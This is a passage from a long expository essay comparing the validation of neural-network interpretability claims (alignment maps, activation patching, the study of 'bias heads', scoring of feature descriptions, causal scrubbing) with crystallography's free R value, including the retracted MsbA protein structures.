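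To find the matching part, the researcher uses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations h in new coordinates. One block of these coordinates stands for the variable. The researcher swaps that block with its value from another input and converts the result back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h)))

In DAS, the map φ can only rotate or reflect the activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, a complicated enough φ can identify each input from its activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that produce that answer,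 so φ performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and finding one from limited data might be impossible. So Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. On held-out sentences, the maps matched the algorithm 100% of the time, even in randomly initialized models, which cannot do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

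The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map fitted almost perfectly at every step, including before training. A linear map came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. Its score rose roughly in line with the model's performance, so the linear restriction made the result informative, at least in this case.

Flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. In a smaller network that compares pairs of inputs, one of three proposed algorithms scored about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small, since the network seems to contain the necessary information. But a larger map would also make a good score less meaningful. They call this a dilemma because some networks appear to store information non-linearly, which a linear map may miss. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how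 complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

### What a patch compares and how researchers score it

Even with a fixed method, a researcher has to choose a metric. In the dispute over the layer 8 MLP, patching reduced the gap between the two names by 46.7%, but the model switched to the other name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a gap can halve without affecting behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

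GPT-2 starts with a much larger gap than that, averaging about 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of the gap would leave odds of about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a single component may matter without being able to change the answer alone. Both metrics are reasonable. The gap is better for testing whether a component contributes, and the switching rate for testing whether it decides the answer. But a researcher who reports only one can make the same patch look important or irrelevant.

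The choice of inputs also limits what a patch can transfer, because it can only transfer information that differs between the original input and the altered one, often called the corrupted input. For example, it can transfer the order of the names if they change places, or the identity of the correct name if the names are replaced.

Wu and colleagues looked for both the name order and the correct name in GPT-2 small. Patching along the direction for name order matched the expected answer about 11% of the time just before layer 8 and 69% just after it. The correct name appeared only from layer 9 onward. This fits the order of steps in the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. However, a researcher who looked for only one of the two could conclude that "the mechanism" is in layer 8 or layer 9, depending on which one they chose.

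### The heads that seemed to measure bias

Researchers using the methods above at least test whether the named variable affects the output in the expected way. Some researchers instead name a concept based on a statistic alone. They score attention heads for social bias, then ablate the highest-scoring ones to make the model fairer. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined one such method, DiffHeads, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

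The method uses questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. In Alam's version, a response is unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges. Each head gets one score on the unfair responses and another on the fair ones. The "bias heads" are those that rank highly only on the unfair responses.

Picking a group usually takes fewer words than declining to pick one, so Alam suspected that the scores reflected response length. Alam made a second map of the heads from the same scores, splitting the responses by length and ignoring fairness. The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. In Qwen, nine of the top ten bias heads were also among the ten most strongly linked to short responses. Four further checks also supported this explanation.

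All this evidence was correlational, and the explanation turned out to be wrong. Alam asked the same 60 questions with four prompts, including one requesting a detailed answer and one requesting a single short sentence. This produced long unfair responses and short fair ones, which the original data mostly lacked. Across all the prompts, the selected heads' score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length, but the results within each prompt were very different.

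| Prompt | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with unfairness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed answer | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

For the one-sentence prompt, length explained about 1% of the variation in the score. Most of the overall correlation came from differences between the prompts. Alam's choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variation, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the fairness label. The prompts differed in wording, format and where the instruction appeared, so it is still unclear what the heads respond to.

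The correlations with unfairness may not support the original method, because the heads could be tracking either a stereotype or just a word like "women". A response can be unfair only if it names the group it picks. For the one-sentence prompt, the fairness label and the presence of a group's name matched in 59 of 60 responses, so this data can't distinguish the two explanations.

Ablating the bias heads did not make either model fairer. Ablating one set of heads in Llama seemed to lower the rate of unfair responses by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the output became impossible to classify. As a check, Alam ablated the heads that ranked highly only on fair responses. This made 8 fair responses unfair in Qwen and 13 in Llama, with no changes in the other direction, so the experiment could detect an effect. Alam chose the heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original study,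 so a larger sample might yield better heads.

### When several explanations pass every test

Alam could reject the length explanation because its prediction was wrong. Researchers can't do this when several explanations make the same predictions on every available test, as with the hundreds of logic-gate interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found, on average, for each circuit in their XOR network.

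One circuit can have many readings because a researcher who treats a neuron as a logic gate has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. If everything above 0.1 counts as 1, the neuron computes OR. If only 0.9 does, it computes AND, and if the cutoff falls between 0.4 and 0.5, it copies the first input. Each of these readings passes the test as long as the later neurons have readings consistent with it, and the number of possible readings multiplies with each neuron.

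Méloux and colleagues had similar results when they started with complete algorithms. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match. When the researchers started with circuits instead, no network had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one.

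They then trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the whole network contains any valid circuit, it must contain at least 3,209. Those layers were still only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about language models, but it makes it harder to assume that the problem is limited to networks with four possible inputs.

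*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also with Méloux as lead author, traces non-identifiability to two sources. Underspecification occurs when many explanations fit the same observations, and mainly affects methods such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Overdetermination occurs when the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour, and mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery. For example, the backup name movers keep GPT-2 small working when the main ones are removed. Researchers can reduce underspecification by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, but they need more targeted interventions to address overdetermination.

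*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists non-identifiability as one of four ways an interpretability result can fail. Another is estimation error, where the result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, as with the concepts that Bolukbasi and colleagues inferred from a single dataset. A third is misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Wu and colleagues encountered this when they looked for name order in individual attention heads of layer 8. Each head alone scored 0%, apparently because the information is spread across many heads.

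The remaining failure is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. The scores of the bias heads, for example, were reproducible, with a reliability above 0.95, but nobody had shown that they measured bias. More data mostly reduces estimation error, so it would make these scores more precise without showing whether they measure bias.

### Whose expectation was it?

Only some of these cases involve a researcher's expectations. The enumeration of XOR circuits involves none, because a program listed every possibility. DAS and the flexible maps are closer to borrowed phases in crystallography, because the hypothesis is part of the calculation. Makelov et al. and Sutter et al. produced this model bias on purpose.

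People's readiness to see patterns affected the BERT results. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and another found 1.6, although the annotators did not all look at the same sets. The choice of metric in the subspace dispute is harder to judge. Each side preferred the number that suited its conclusion, but each also gave a sensible reason and discussed the other number openly.

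Alam's study shows most clearly how researchers can seem to find the mechanism they expect. Before running the four-prompt experiment, Alam expected the heads to track length and made four specific predictions. The two about length held when Alam combined the prompts, while the two about the fairness label failed. Without the comparison within each prompt, the combined correlation would have looked like another confirmation that the heads track length.

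Permissive methods and researchers' expectations also worsen each other's effects. If thousands of explanations would pass a method's tests, a researcher who tries only a few will probably report one they already had in mind. This can happen without cherry-picking, because the researcher may never have seen a result that counted against that explanation.

### Whether one explanation is correct

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that a network has one correct explanation, take a realist view. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is a simplified model that is good or bad for a purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic side and tries to make it precise. Let q be a question about the network, such as what it would output if someone ablated a certain head, and let μ describe which questions matter and how much. An explanation e then has an average error of

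L(e) = E_{q∼μ}[D(q(network), S_e(q))]

where q(network) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the answer that e gives, and D measures how far apart they are. The researcher is free to choose the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error. After that, it is a matter of fact which explanation has the lowest error, although several may tie. If they tie because they all answer every question perfectly, removing questions can't break the tie, but adding questions might.

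A researcher could still choose questions that favour a particular explanation. The proposal only requires them to state the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Realists need a similar disclosure, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm if the evidence fits several.

The disagreement matters most when researchers decide what counts as success. The direction in the layer 8 MLP gives them a weak way to influence GPT-2's output, but it is misleading if they want to know how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence. Physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics because both give the same predictions. Interpretability researchers usually have no such guarantee, and two explanations that give the same predictions on every input tested so far may differ on the next one.

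## The free R value and the wrong structures that passed it

Crystallographers can set some measurements aside before fitting a model, then check how well the model predicts them. Nearly all of them now do this, and the resulting score, the free R value or R-free, is the standard guard against overfitting. Even so, one laboratory published five papers between 2001 and 2005 on structures in which almost every atom was in the wrong place, and the R-free values in those papers looked acceptable.

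### Why the ordinary R value misleads

A finished model predicts an amplitude for every spot in the diffraction pattern. The R value adds up the differences between the measured and predicted amplitudes and divides by the total measured amplitude:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − k|F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

Here F_obs is the measured wave amplitude, F_calc is the amplitude calculated from the model, and k puts the two on the same scale. Perfect agreement would give an R of 0. A model with the right number of atoms in random positions would give about 0.59 (exactly 2 − √2, from the average difference between two unrelated amplitudes). Crystallographers often write R as a percentage, so 0.25 is 25%.

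A low R can mislead because refinement adjusts the atoms to reduce almost exactly this quantity. Kleywegt (2006) explains in *Model versus experimental data* that a crystallographer can lower R more or less at will by adding adjustable parameters, leaving out data, or loosening the restraints that keep bond lengths and angles realistic. For years, crystallographers took an R below 0.25 as a sign that a model was essentially correct. Then researchers deliberately traced protein chains the wrong way through their density and found they could refine these models to deceptively low R values.

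Brunger, Adams and Rice (2006), in *Cross validation*, started from a good structure of the enzyme penicillopepsin at 1.8 Å, removed more and more of the fine detail from the data, and refined the model again each time. R improved even though the atoms drifted further from their original positions. The usual estimates of the error in the atoms' positions hardly changed when calculated from all the data, whereas estimates from held-out data rose with the true error and stayed close to it.

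### Scoring the model on spots it was not fitted to

Axel Brünger proposed the free R value, or R-free, in 1992. The crystallographer picks 5% to 10% of the spots at random as a test set and refines the model against the rest, the working set (Fabiola, Korostelev and Chapman, 2006, *Bias in cross-validated free R factors*). R-free uses the same formula as R but sums only over the test set.

This works because every atom contributes to every spot. If refinement moves an atom closer to its true position, the predictions tend to improve for the test spots too. Moving the atom to match measurement errors in the working spots doesn't improve those predictions, because the test spots have different errors. Xplor-NIH's *Cross-validation*, a manual page for refinement software, describes a run in which R-free falls even though the program never fits the test spots. If R-free rose at some stage, such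 as after the crystallographer added water molecules, that step would have made the phases worse.

Crystallographers care most about the phases. The CCP4 wiki's *Test set*, a guide for users of a common software suite, quotes Brünger's 1997 statement that R-free had been "highly correlated with the phase accuracy" in every test calculation up to then. Because this correlation was observed in tests, it may not hold for a model unlike the ones tested.

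The gap between R and R-free is a sign of overfitting. Suppose we fit p parameters to n measurements by ordinary least squares, with noise of size σ. The typical error is then about σ√(1 − p/n) on the measurements we fitted and σ√(1 + p/n) on new ones. With one parameter for every five measurements, these are 0.89σ and 1.10σ, a ratio of 1.22. An R of 0.20 would then correspond to an R-free of about 0.245, which is close to the average for published protein structures. Real refinement is more complicated, partly because the restraints act like extra measurements.

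Kleywegt repeats Brünger's advice to treat any model with an R-free above 0.40 with caution, and adds that the gap between R-free and R should be small. But the gap can be too small. *PDB_REDO*, which describes a program that refines published structures again, labels an R-free as biased if it is lower than R or if the gap is much smaller than expected, because someone may have used the test spots in refinement. *On the use of logarithmic scales for analysis of diffraction data* reports gaps close to zero, or even negative, at every level of resolution in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures.

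Crystallographers quickly adopted the free R value. According to Proteopedia's *Free R*, 89% of the X-ray structures deposited from 1991 to 1995 had no free R value, compared with 21% from 1996 to 2000 and 1.8% from 2001 to 2005.

### Small test sets and R-complete

R-free depends on which spots happen to be in the test set. Its standard error is roughly R-free divided by the square root of the number of test spots, so an R-free of 0.25 from 1,000 spots has an error of about 0.008. Phil Jeffrey, a crystallographer at Princeton, used this rule on a mailing list to tell a colleague that differences of about 0.001 meant nothing. The CCP4 wiki gives a later formula by Ian Tickle that divides by the square root of twice the number of test spots, which would reduce the error to about 0.006.

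The error matters less when a crystallographer compares two stages of the same refinement. As Ian Tickle (2019) explained in another online discussion, the test spots stay the same throughout a run, so their peculiarities affect both stages similarly. But the error matters a lot with a small dataset. One user of the Phenix software had only about 2,800 spots, so a 5% test set would have contained 140, and the error on an R-free of 0.25 would have been about 0.02. A larger test set would have left less data for building the model.

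R-complete avoids this choice. The crystallographer divides all the spots into groups, say 20, and refines the model 20 times, leaving out a different group each time. The errors on the left-out spots are then combined into a single R value, so every spot is used for testing once. In *New method to compute Rcomplete enables maximum likelihood refinement for small datasets*, Luebben and Gruene (2015) found that R-complete has as little bias as R-free and varies much less. In *A trimethoprim derivative impedes antibiotic resistance evolution*, test sets of 763 and 512 spots were too small to give a stable R-free, so the researchers rotated through 20 sets instead. *Protein structure determination by electron diffraction using a single three-dimensional nanocrystal* describes a version with 500 sets.

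Tim Gruene (2018) told the user with 2,800 spots that crystallographers adopted R-free only because R-complete took too long to compute in the 1990s. R-complete now takes a few minutes for datasets of that kind. *Complete Cross Validation in Crystallography* adds that R is too low and R-complete too high by the same amount, so the true value lies halfway between them. This matches the least-squares example, where the squared errors are σ²(1 − p/n) and σ²(1 + p/n).

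Crystallographers disagree about whether the test spots must be excluded from refinement from the start. Gruene calls this requirement an "urban myth" and says that leaving spots out removes their influence on the model, provided that refinement continues until the model settles. Krause, Niepötter and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of experimental charge-density refinement strategies*, shift the atoms at random first to help remove that influence. *Complete Cross Validation in Crystallography* objects that the shifted models may settle into different structures, which would make the combined score meaningless. *PDB_REDO* takes the most cautious approach and treats R-free as biased whenever the program has to create a new test set.

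Gruene's point seems reasonable for small adjustments that refinement can reverse. But refinement can't reverse a decision someone made after looking at a map of all the data, such as which helix the protein chain enters next. The five retracted papers contained mistakes of this kind.

### A mirror image that passed every check

The papers came from Geoffrey Chang's laboratory and described MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that transport molecules across bacterial membranes. Chang and colleagues retracted the papers in 2006 and 2007. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, reconstructed what went wrong.

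Chang and colleagues determined their phases experimentally, from crystals soaked in compounds of osmium, mercury or arsenic. Heavy atoms like these cause a slight difference in amplitude between the spot labelled (h, k, l) and the opposite spot, (−h, −k, −l). Crystallographers use these differences to locate the heavy atoms and then work out the phases. A bug in a program written in the laboratory swapped the two measurements in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference.

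We can see what the swap did from the formula for the wave behind a spot:

F(h) = Σ f_j e^(2πi h·r_j)

Here h stands for the spot's three labels, r_j is the position of atom j, and f_j describes how it scatters X-rays. If every atom moves from r_j to −r_j, the protein turns into its mirror image and F(h) becomes the old F(−h). The swapped data were therefore exactly what a mirror-image crystal would have produced. They were consistent with one another, so no test of internal consistency could have exposed the mistake.

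Jeffrey confirmed this by reversing the sign in two sound datasets from other proteins. Crystallographers use a correlation to judge whether phasing has worked. At 1.8 Å, it was 73.5% with the correct sign and 73.6% with the wrong one. At 3.8 Å, the figures were 64.8% and 64.3%. The maps made with the correct and wrong signs were mirror images of each other and about equally clear.

A mirrored map should be recognizable because it shows a protein's helices as left-handed, when they are nearly always right-handed. In Jeffrey's second test protein, the direction of the helices was clear at 3.8 Å but very hard to see at 4.5 Å, the resolution of the first MsbA structure. Chang and his co-author Roth had described their map as having "excellent quality for tracing a polypeptide chain", and they built an ordinary right-handed protein into it. Many of the helices they placed corresponded to real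 ones, but the chain ran through them incorrectly. The density between the helices was broken, so they also connected some of them in the wrong order. They had no crystals with selenium in the protein's methionines, which would have marked known points along the chain and could have revealed the error.

### Bringing R-free down

R-free did indicate a possible problem. The model of MsbA from the bacterium *E. coli* had an R of 38% and an R-free of 45%. Structures at a similar resolution in the Protein Data Bank had an average R-free of 33% and a maximum of 45%.

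Chang and Roth attributed the high value to disorder, meaning that the molecules in the crystal differed from one another. To represent this, they refined 16 copies of the model at once and let each move separately. R-free fell from 45% to 38%, but R fell from 38% to 27%, so the gap between them grew from 7 to 11 points. They later did the same with MsbA from *Vibrio cholerae*, where R-free fell from 41% to 33% and the gap grew from 3 to 9 points.

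The lower R-free was at least partly real, and Jeffrey accepts that the 16 copies represented the data better. Sixteen scattered copies amount to a blurred model, and if the atoms are in the wrong places, a blurred model can predict the spots better than a sharp one. The mistake was to read the improvement as a sign of disorder in the crystal when it came from errors in the structure. Held-out data can show that one model predicts better than another, but researchers still have to work out why.

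The extra copies multiplied the number of parameters by 16, at a resolution where data were already scarce. The paper reported both numbers, and readers should have recognized from the widening gap between them that the extra copies were also fitting noise.

For three of the later structures, Chang and colleagues also left out spots whose amplitudes were less than twice the estimated error. Weak spots are still informative, because the waves from all the atoms nearly cancel there, and a wrong model is unlikely to predict that. Jeffrey shows that applying this cutoff to the corrected *E. coli* structure removes about a third of the data and lowers R-free from 31% to 28%.

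The corrected versions of four of the structures offer a rough test of how much R-free could reveal. The table lists values in percent and the gap between R-free and R in percentage points.

| Structure | R-free, wrong model | Gap, wrong model | R-free, corrected model | Gap, corrected model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MsbA, *E. coli* | 38 | 11 | 31 | 3 |
| MsbA, *Salmonella typhimurium* | 33 | 5 | 36 | 2 |
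| EmrE with a bound molecule | 35 | 7 | 36 | 3 |
| EmrE alone | 35 | 3 | 36 | 2 |

In three of the four cases, the wrong model had the lower R-free. The comparison isn't quite fair because the wrong models had several copies, and the two EmrE models also benefited from the cutoff. But any researcher can make those choices, and a reader who sees only the final R-free cannot subtract their effect. The gap was a better guide, although a difference between 3 and 2 would not have persuaded anyone to reject the last structure.

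Jeffrey thinks Chang and colleagues cared more about getting R-free into the "publishable range" than about checking how the model fitted the density. If journals and reviewers treat a score as a threshold, researchers have a reason to keep changing the refinement until they reach it. Each change may have a respectable justification, which here was crystal disorder. The test spots then influence the model through the researchers' choices, even if the program never fits the model to them.

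### When test spots have near-copies in the working set

Chang and colleagues also chose their test spots at random, which is normal practice but assumes that test and working spots are independent. The repeating unit of the *E. coli* crystal contained eight copies of MsbA. If such copies are alike, parts of the diffraction pattern nearly repeat in other directions, so a test spot can closely resemble spots in the working set. An interpretability researcher would have a similar problem after randomly splitting sentences from the same few templates into working and test sets.

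Fabiola and colleagues point out that some of this leakage occurs in every protein crystal. Disordered water fills part of the crystal, so there are more spots than anyone needs to describe the protein, and neighbouring spots carry overlapping information. If we treat the molecule as a sphere of radius r, the relation between two spots a distance H apart in the pattern is

G = 3(sin x − x cos x)/x³, where x = 2πHr

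G equals 1 when H is 0 and first reaches 0 when Hr is about 0.72. To measure the leak, Fabiola and colleagues removed the close neighbours of some test spots from the working set, along with spots related to them by symmetry. They left the neighbours of other test spots in place and calculated an R-free value for each group of test spots from the same refined models.

For two proteins without this kind of symmetry, removing the neighbours raised R-free from 21.1% to 21.5% and from 30.3% to 31.0%. For the shell of adeno-associated virus, which had 180 related copies, it rose from 33.9% to 37.0%. R was 33.6%, so the usual R-free had added almost no information beyond R. Many researchers, including Chapman, had taken the small gap between R and R-free in virus structures to mean that there was little overfitting.

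Fabiola and colleagues showed the consequences most clearly in an experiment on a rhinovirus, a cause of the common cold, with 15 related copies. They gradually gave the diffraction data more weight relative to realistic bond lengths and angles. The usual R-free kept falling even when the typical error in bond length reached 0.8 Å, about half the length of a carbon–carbon bond. The remedy at the time was to choose test spots in thin shells of equal resolution, so that symmetry-related spots would be either all in the test set or all outside it. This failed too, because spots just outside a shell are still neighbours of those inside. Once they removed these neighbours as well, R-free was lowest when the bond lengths were realistic.

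The full remedy would require excluding about 20 neighbours of an ordinary test spot, and with many copies the exclusions can use up most of the data. Fabiola and colleagues conclude that an unbiased R-free may be impossible with 15 copies at the resolutions crystallographers usually achieve.

Some crystallographers doubt that the leak matters when there are only a few copies. In the discussion with Tickle, Edward Berry described refining a structure as two separate copies, although the crystal's symmetry makes them identical. When he chose test spots at random, 86% had their exact partner in the working set. R-free averaged 25.23% over ten runs, and the average was the same when he kept partners in the same set. Jonathan Cooper compared random test sets with thin shells for several familiar structures and also found no significant difference.

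These results conflict less with those of Fabiola and colleagues than they seem to. The spread between Berry's runs leaves an uncertainty of about 0.3 points in the difference, so he could easily have missed an effect of half a point. Berry was also testing a claim that the leak arises only if refinement forces the copies to stay alike, and Cooper did not force them to. If the program forces them to, a change to one copy changes all of them, and whatever improves the fit to a working spot is likely to improve the fit to its partner. Chang and Roth used restraints of this kind on their eight copies, so the leak probably lowered their R-free, but Jeffrey says it is not simple to work out by how much.

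Tickle gives a theoretical reason for doubt. The measurement errors at two symmetry-related spots should be independent even if the amplitudes are similar, so fitting the error at one should not improve the fit at the other. This argument is not decisive, because most of the mismatch between the models and the data comes from flaws in the models, and the same flaw can appear in every copy of the molecule.

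### The first structure and the ones that followed

After 2001, each new structure had its own experimental phases, which should have given Chang and colleagues another chance to find the mistake. Jeffrey concludes that the earlier structures influenced how they interpreted the new maps, particularly the order in which they connected the helices. This bias came from the people interpreting the maps, because the phases were independent of the old model. The sign error recurred, so the new maps were also mirror images. Several of them had a resolution of 3.7 or 3.8 Å, and Jeffrey could see the direction of the helices in a test map at that resolution.

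Comparing the models with a known protein would not have helped much either. One part of MsbA resembles HisP, a bacterial protein whose structure was already available. For the *E. coli* version, the correct model matched HisP at 90 positions and the wrong one at only 44. For the *Salmonella* version, the wrong model matched better, with 195 positions at a typical distance of 1.3 Å, compared with 176 positions at 1.5 Å for the correct one. Jeffrey suggests this may be because the researchers knew about the resemblance before they built the model. If so, the closer match came from their own expectations and was not independent support for the structure.

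Other laboratories exposed the errors in 2006. Dawson and Locher published the structure of a related bacterial transporter that was inconsistent with the published MsbA structure, and Tate reviewed the conflicting evidence on EmrE. Until then, other researchers had relied on the wrong structures in their own work. The models were harder to check because some of the deposited files contained only one atom for each amino acid.

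### Mistakes too small for a global score

MsbA was wrong almost everywhere, yet R-free did not clearly reveal it. A local mistake is harder still to see in a single number for the whole model. Suppose a crystallographer adds a drug molecule of 20 atoms to an otherwise correct model of 2,000 similar atoms, and the drug isn't there. The false atoms have 1% of the total scattering power, so their waves have about 10% of the typical amplitude. Most of these waves are partly out of step with the protein's, which reduces their effect, and on their own they would produce an R value of about 0.064. Independent errors combine as squares, so an R-free of 0.25 would rise to

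√(0.25² + 0.064²) ≈ 0.258

The change in R-free is about one standard error with 1,000 test spots. The crystallographer might notice it by comparing R-free with and without the drug on the same test spots, but a reader who sees only the final value could not. The change would be smaller in a larger protein.

Even a real improvement on held-out data can come from a detail that makes no physical sense. Krause and colleagues studied the electrons in a small molecule and let four fluorine atoms vibrate unevenly in their model. Their cross-validated score showed no sign of overfitting. But for one of the atoms, the refinement could barely separate the vibration from the shape of the electron cloud, and the fit gave negative probabilities of finding the atom in some places. They removed the terms for uneven vibration from that atom and kept them for the other three. They could do this because they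 knew what a vibrating atom should look like, whereas interpretability researchers often lack such independent knowledge of the mechanism they are testing.

Crystallographers therefore also measure the fit locally. Kleywegt describes a version of R that compares the density calculated from the model with a map based on the data, but only at points around chosen atoms. *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons* describes how Phenix lists the amino acids that fit their density poorly, so that the user can find and correct them. A list like this can help the user notice a falsely modelled drug molecule that R-free would not reveal. But if the map's phases come from the model, the map will be biased towards showing the false drug. R-free avoids this bias because it compares only amplitudes.

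## Testing explanations of neural networks on held-out inputs and interventions

R-free helps show whether a model has fitted noise. A network that gives the same activations on every run has almost no noise to fit, but an explanation of it can still fit accidents of the inputs and experiments that researchers chose. To check for this, researchers need to test the explanation on inputs or experiments they did not use to find it.

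### What researchers can hold out

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes tests of this kind as an average. The researcher draws an input X from a distribution D, such as sentences with two names, and an intervention I from a distribution Π, such as random choices of heads to patch. Each run produces a score Y between 0 and 1, for instance for how well the explanation predicted the result, and the researcher's claim is about

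θ = E[Y(X, I)], where X ∼ D and I ∼ Π

A researcher can hold out new inputs from the same D, inputs from a different D, or a different set of interventions.

New inputs from the same D are the closest equivalent of R-free and the easiest test to pass. Testing on them catches explanations that depend on the particular sentences in the sample. But held-out sentences did not expose the misleading directions described by Makelov and colleagues or the flexible maps described by Sutter and colleagues, so a direct copy of R-free would miss some serious failures.

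Inputs from a different D are a harder test because they can separate things that always occur together in the original data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. However many of these texts the researcher holds out, they can't distinguish a neuron that responds to men from one that responds to doctors. A sentence about a male plumber could. They also mention a real "refusal" feature that researchers identified from chat data, which did not carry over when the same model processed web text.

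An intervention may distinguish between two explanations that predict the same output for every input. For example, a network might add three numbers, a, b and c, and store one intermediate result. One explanation is that it stores a + b, and another is that it stores b + c. Both predict the correct total for every input, so even unfamiliar inputs can't distinguish between them. Researchers could instead run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the stored value with the one from a run on (4, 5, 9). The output would be 9 + 3 = 12 if the network stores a + b, and 1 + 14 = 15 if it stores b + c.

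An explanation that passes an intervention test still needs the other tests, because researchers often run their interventions on familiar inputs. The result also depends on how drastic the interventions are. As Asiaee points out, swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 tests a much weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5.

### Scoring a written description of a feature

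A sparse autoencoder can produce many thousands of features, so researchers often use language models to describe them and check the descriptions. One model, the explainer, is given passages in which a feature is active and generates a short description. A second model, the scorer, is given the description and other passages. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. In detection, it predicts whether the feature is active in each passage. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the description.

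Testing an explanation on held-out inputs is fair if the explainer has not seen the test passages and the scorer can't find the answers without the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found problems with both conditions in public tools and datasets.

Neuronpedia, a public website about the features of language models, stores fuzzing results for GPT-2 small. Its software cuts passages where a feature is active to 17 tokens, centered on the strongest activation. Chen sampled 500 features and found the peak on the middle token in 91.3% of these passages. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positive and negative examples, so guessing gives 0.5.) Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks,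 so Chen rebuilt them from the code and had to infer which version the site had used. A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969 and doesn't depend on the most uncertain part of that reconstruction.

The language models may not have used the middle-token shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also did not find that shortcuts of this kind put features in the wrong order. For 49 features, the simulation scores that a commercial model called Jev produced on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on passages without the position cue. But the level of the scores is a problem, because a scorer could reach 0.838 without reading any descriptions. A score of 0.838 is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are good.

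Chen also trained a small model as a scorer on passages for 360 features and tested it on 100 others. With descriptions, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the activations. The same model trained without any descriptions reached 0.438, or 83% of that score, whereas the original scorer kept only 12% when given a blank description. A model that has always had a description may do badly without one, even if the passages alone contain most of the answer. Blanking the description at test time can therefore greatly understate how much of the answer the passages contain, so a scorer that never had descriptions is a fairer comparison.

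Delphi, an open-source tool from the research group EleutherAI, has a simpler fault. It uses the same random seed to choose passages for the explainer and for the test, so 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature also went to the explainer. If a description worked for 90% of those passages and 70% of the new ones, its score would be 74% instead of 70%.

Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions and marking negative examples in the same way as positive ones. If the marks have the same distribution in both, no rule that uses only the marks can be expected to beat 0.5. Chen proved this but did not build such examples. OpenAI's simulation benchmark is flawed in a different way, because it lists each neuron's five most active passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which was not given the order. Chen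 therefore recommends also reporting how well a scorer ranks tokens within a passage, and printing beside every result the best score of any rule that does not use the description.

In a fairer test, which used randomly cut passages, two scorers did much better with the right descriptions than with shuffled ones. Jev's correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the correlations for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, were 0.194 and 0.019. But these tests compare descriptions only with activations, so researchers have to intervene on a feature to learn whether it affects the network's output.

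### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis about a network into many interventions. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts from the idea that a hypothesis implies which activations researchers can swap without harming the network's performance.

Suppose researchers think that part A of a network checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3, part B checks the second number, and part D checks whether A or B found a number greater than 3. They think that the third number and another part, C, don't matter. If they are right, then when the network reads (5, 6, 7), they should be able to replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) without changing the output, because 8 is also greater than 3. They should also be able to replace C's activation with one from any input.

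The algorithm makes all these swaps in the same run, working backwards from the output. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that gives that part the same value, then repeats the process for whatever feeds into it. For everything else, it uses activations from unrelated inputs. Redwood Research prefers real activations to zeros or averages because the hypothesis is only that C carries no relevant information, and the network might still break if C produced something it never normally produces. The score is the share of performance that remains after the swaps. At 100%, the loss (a measure of the network's error) is unchanged, and at 0% it is as high as with randomly shuffled labels.

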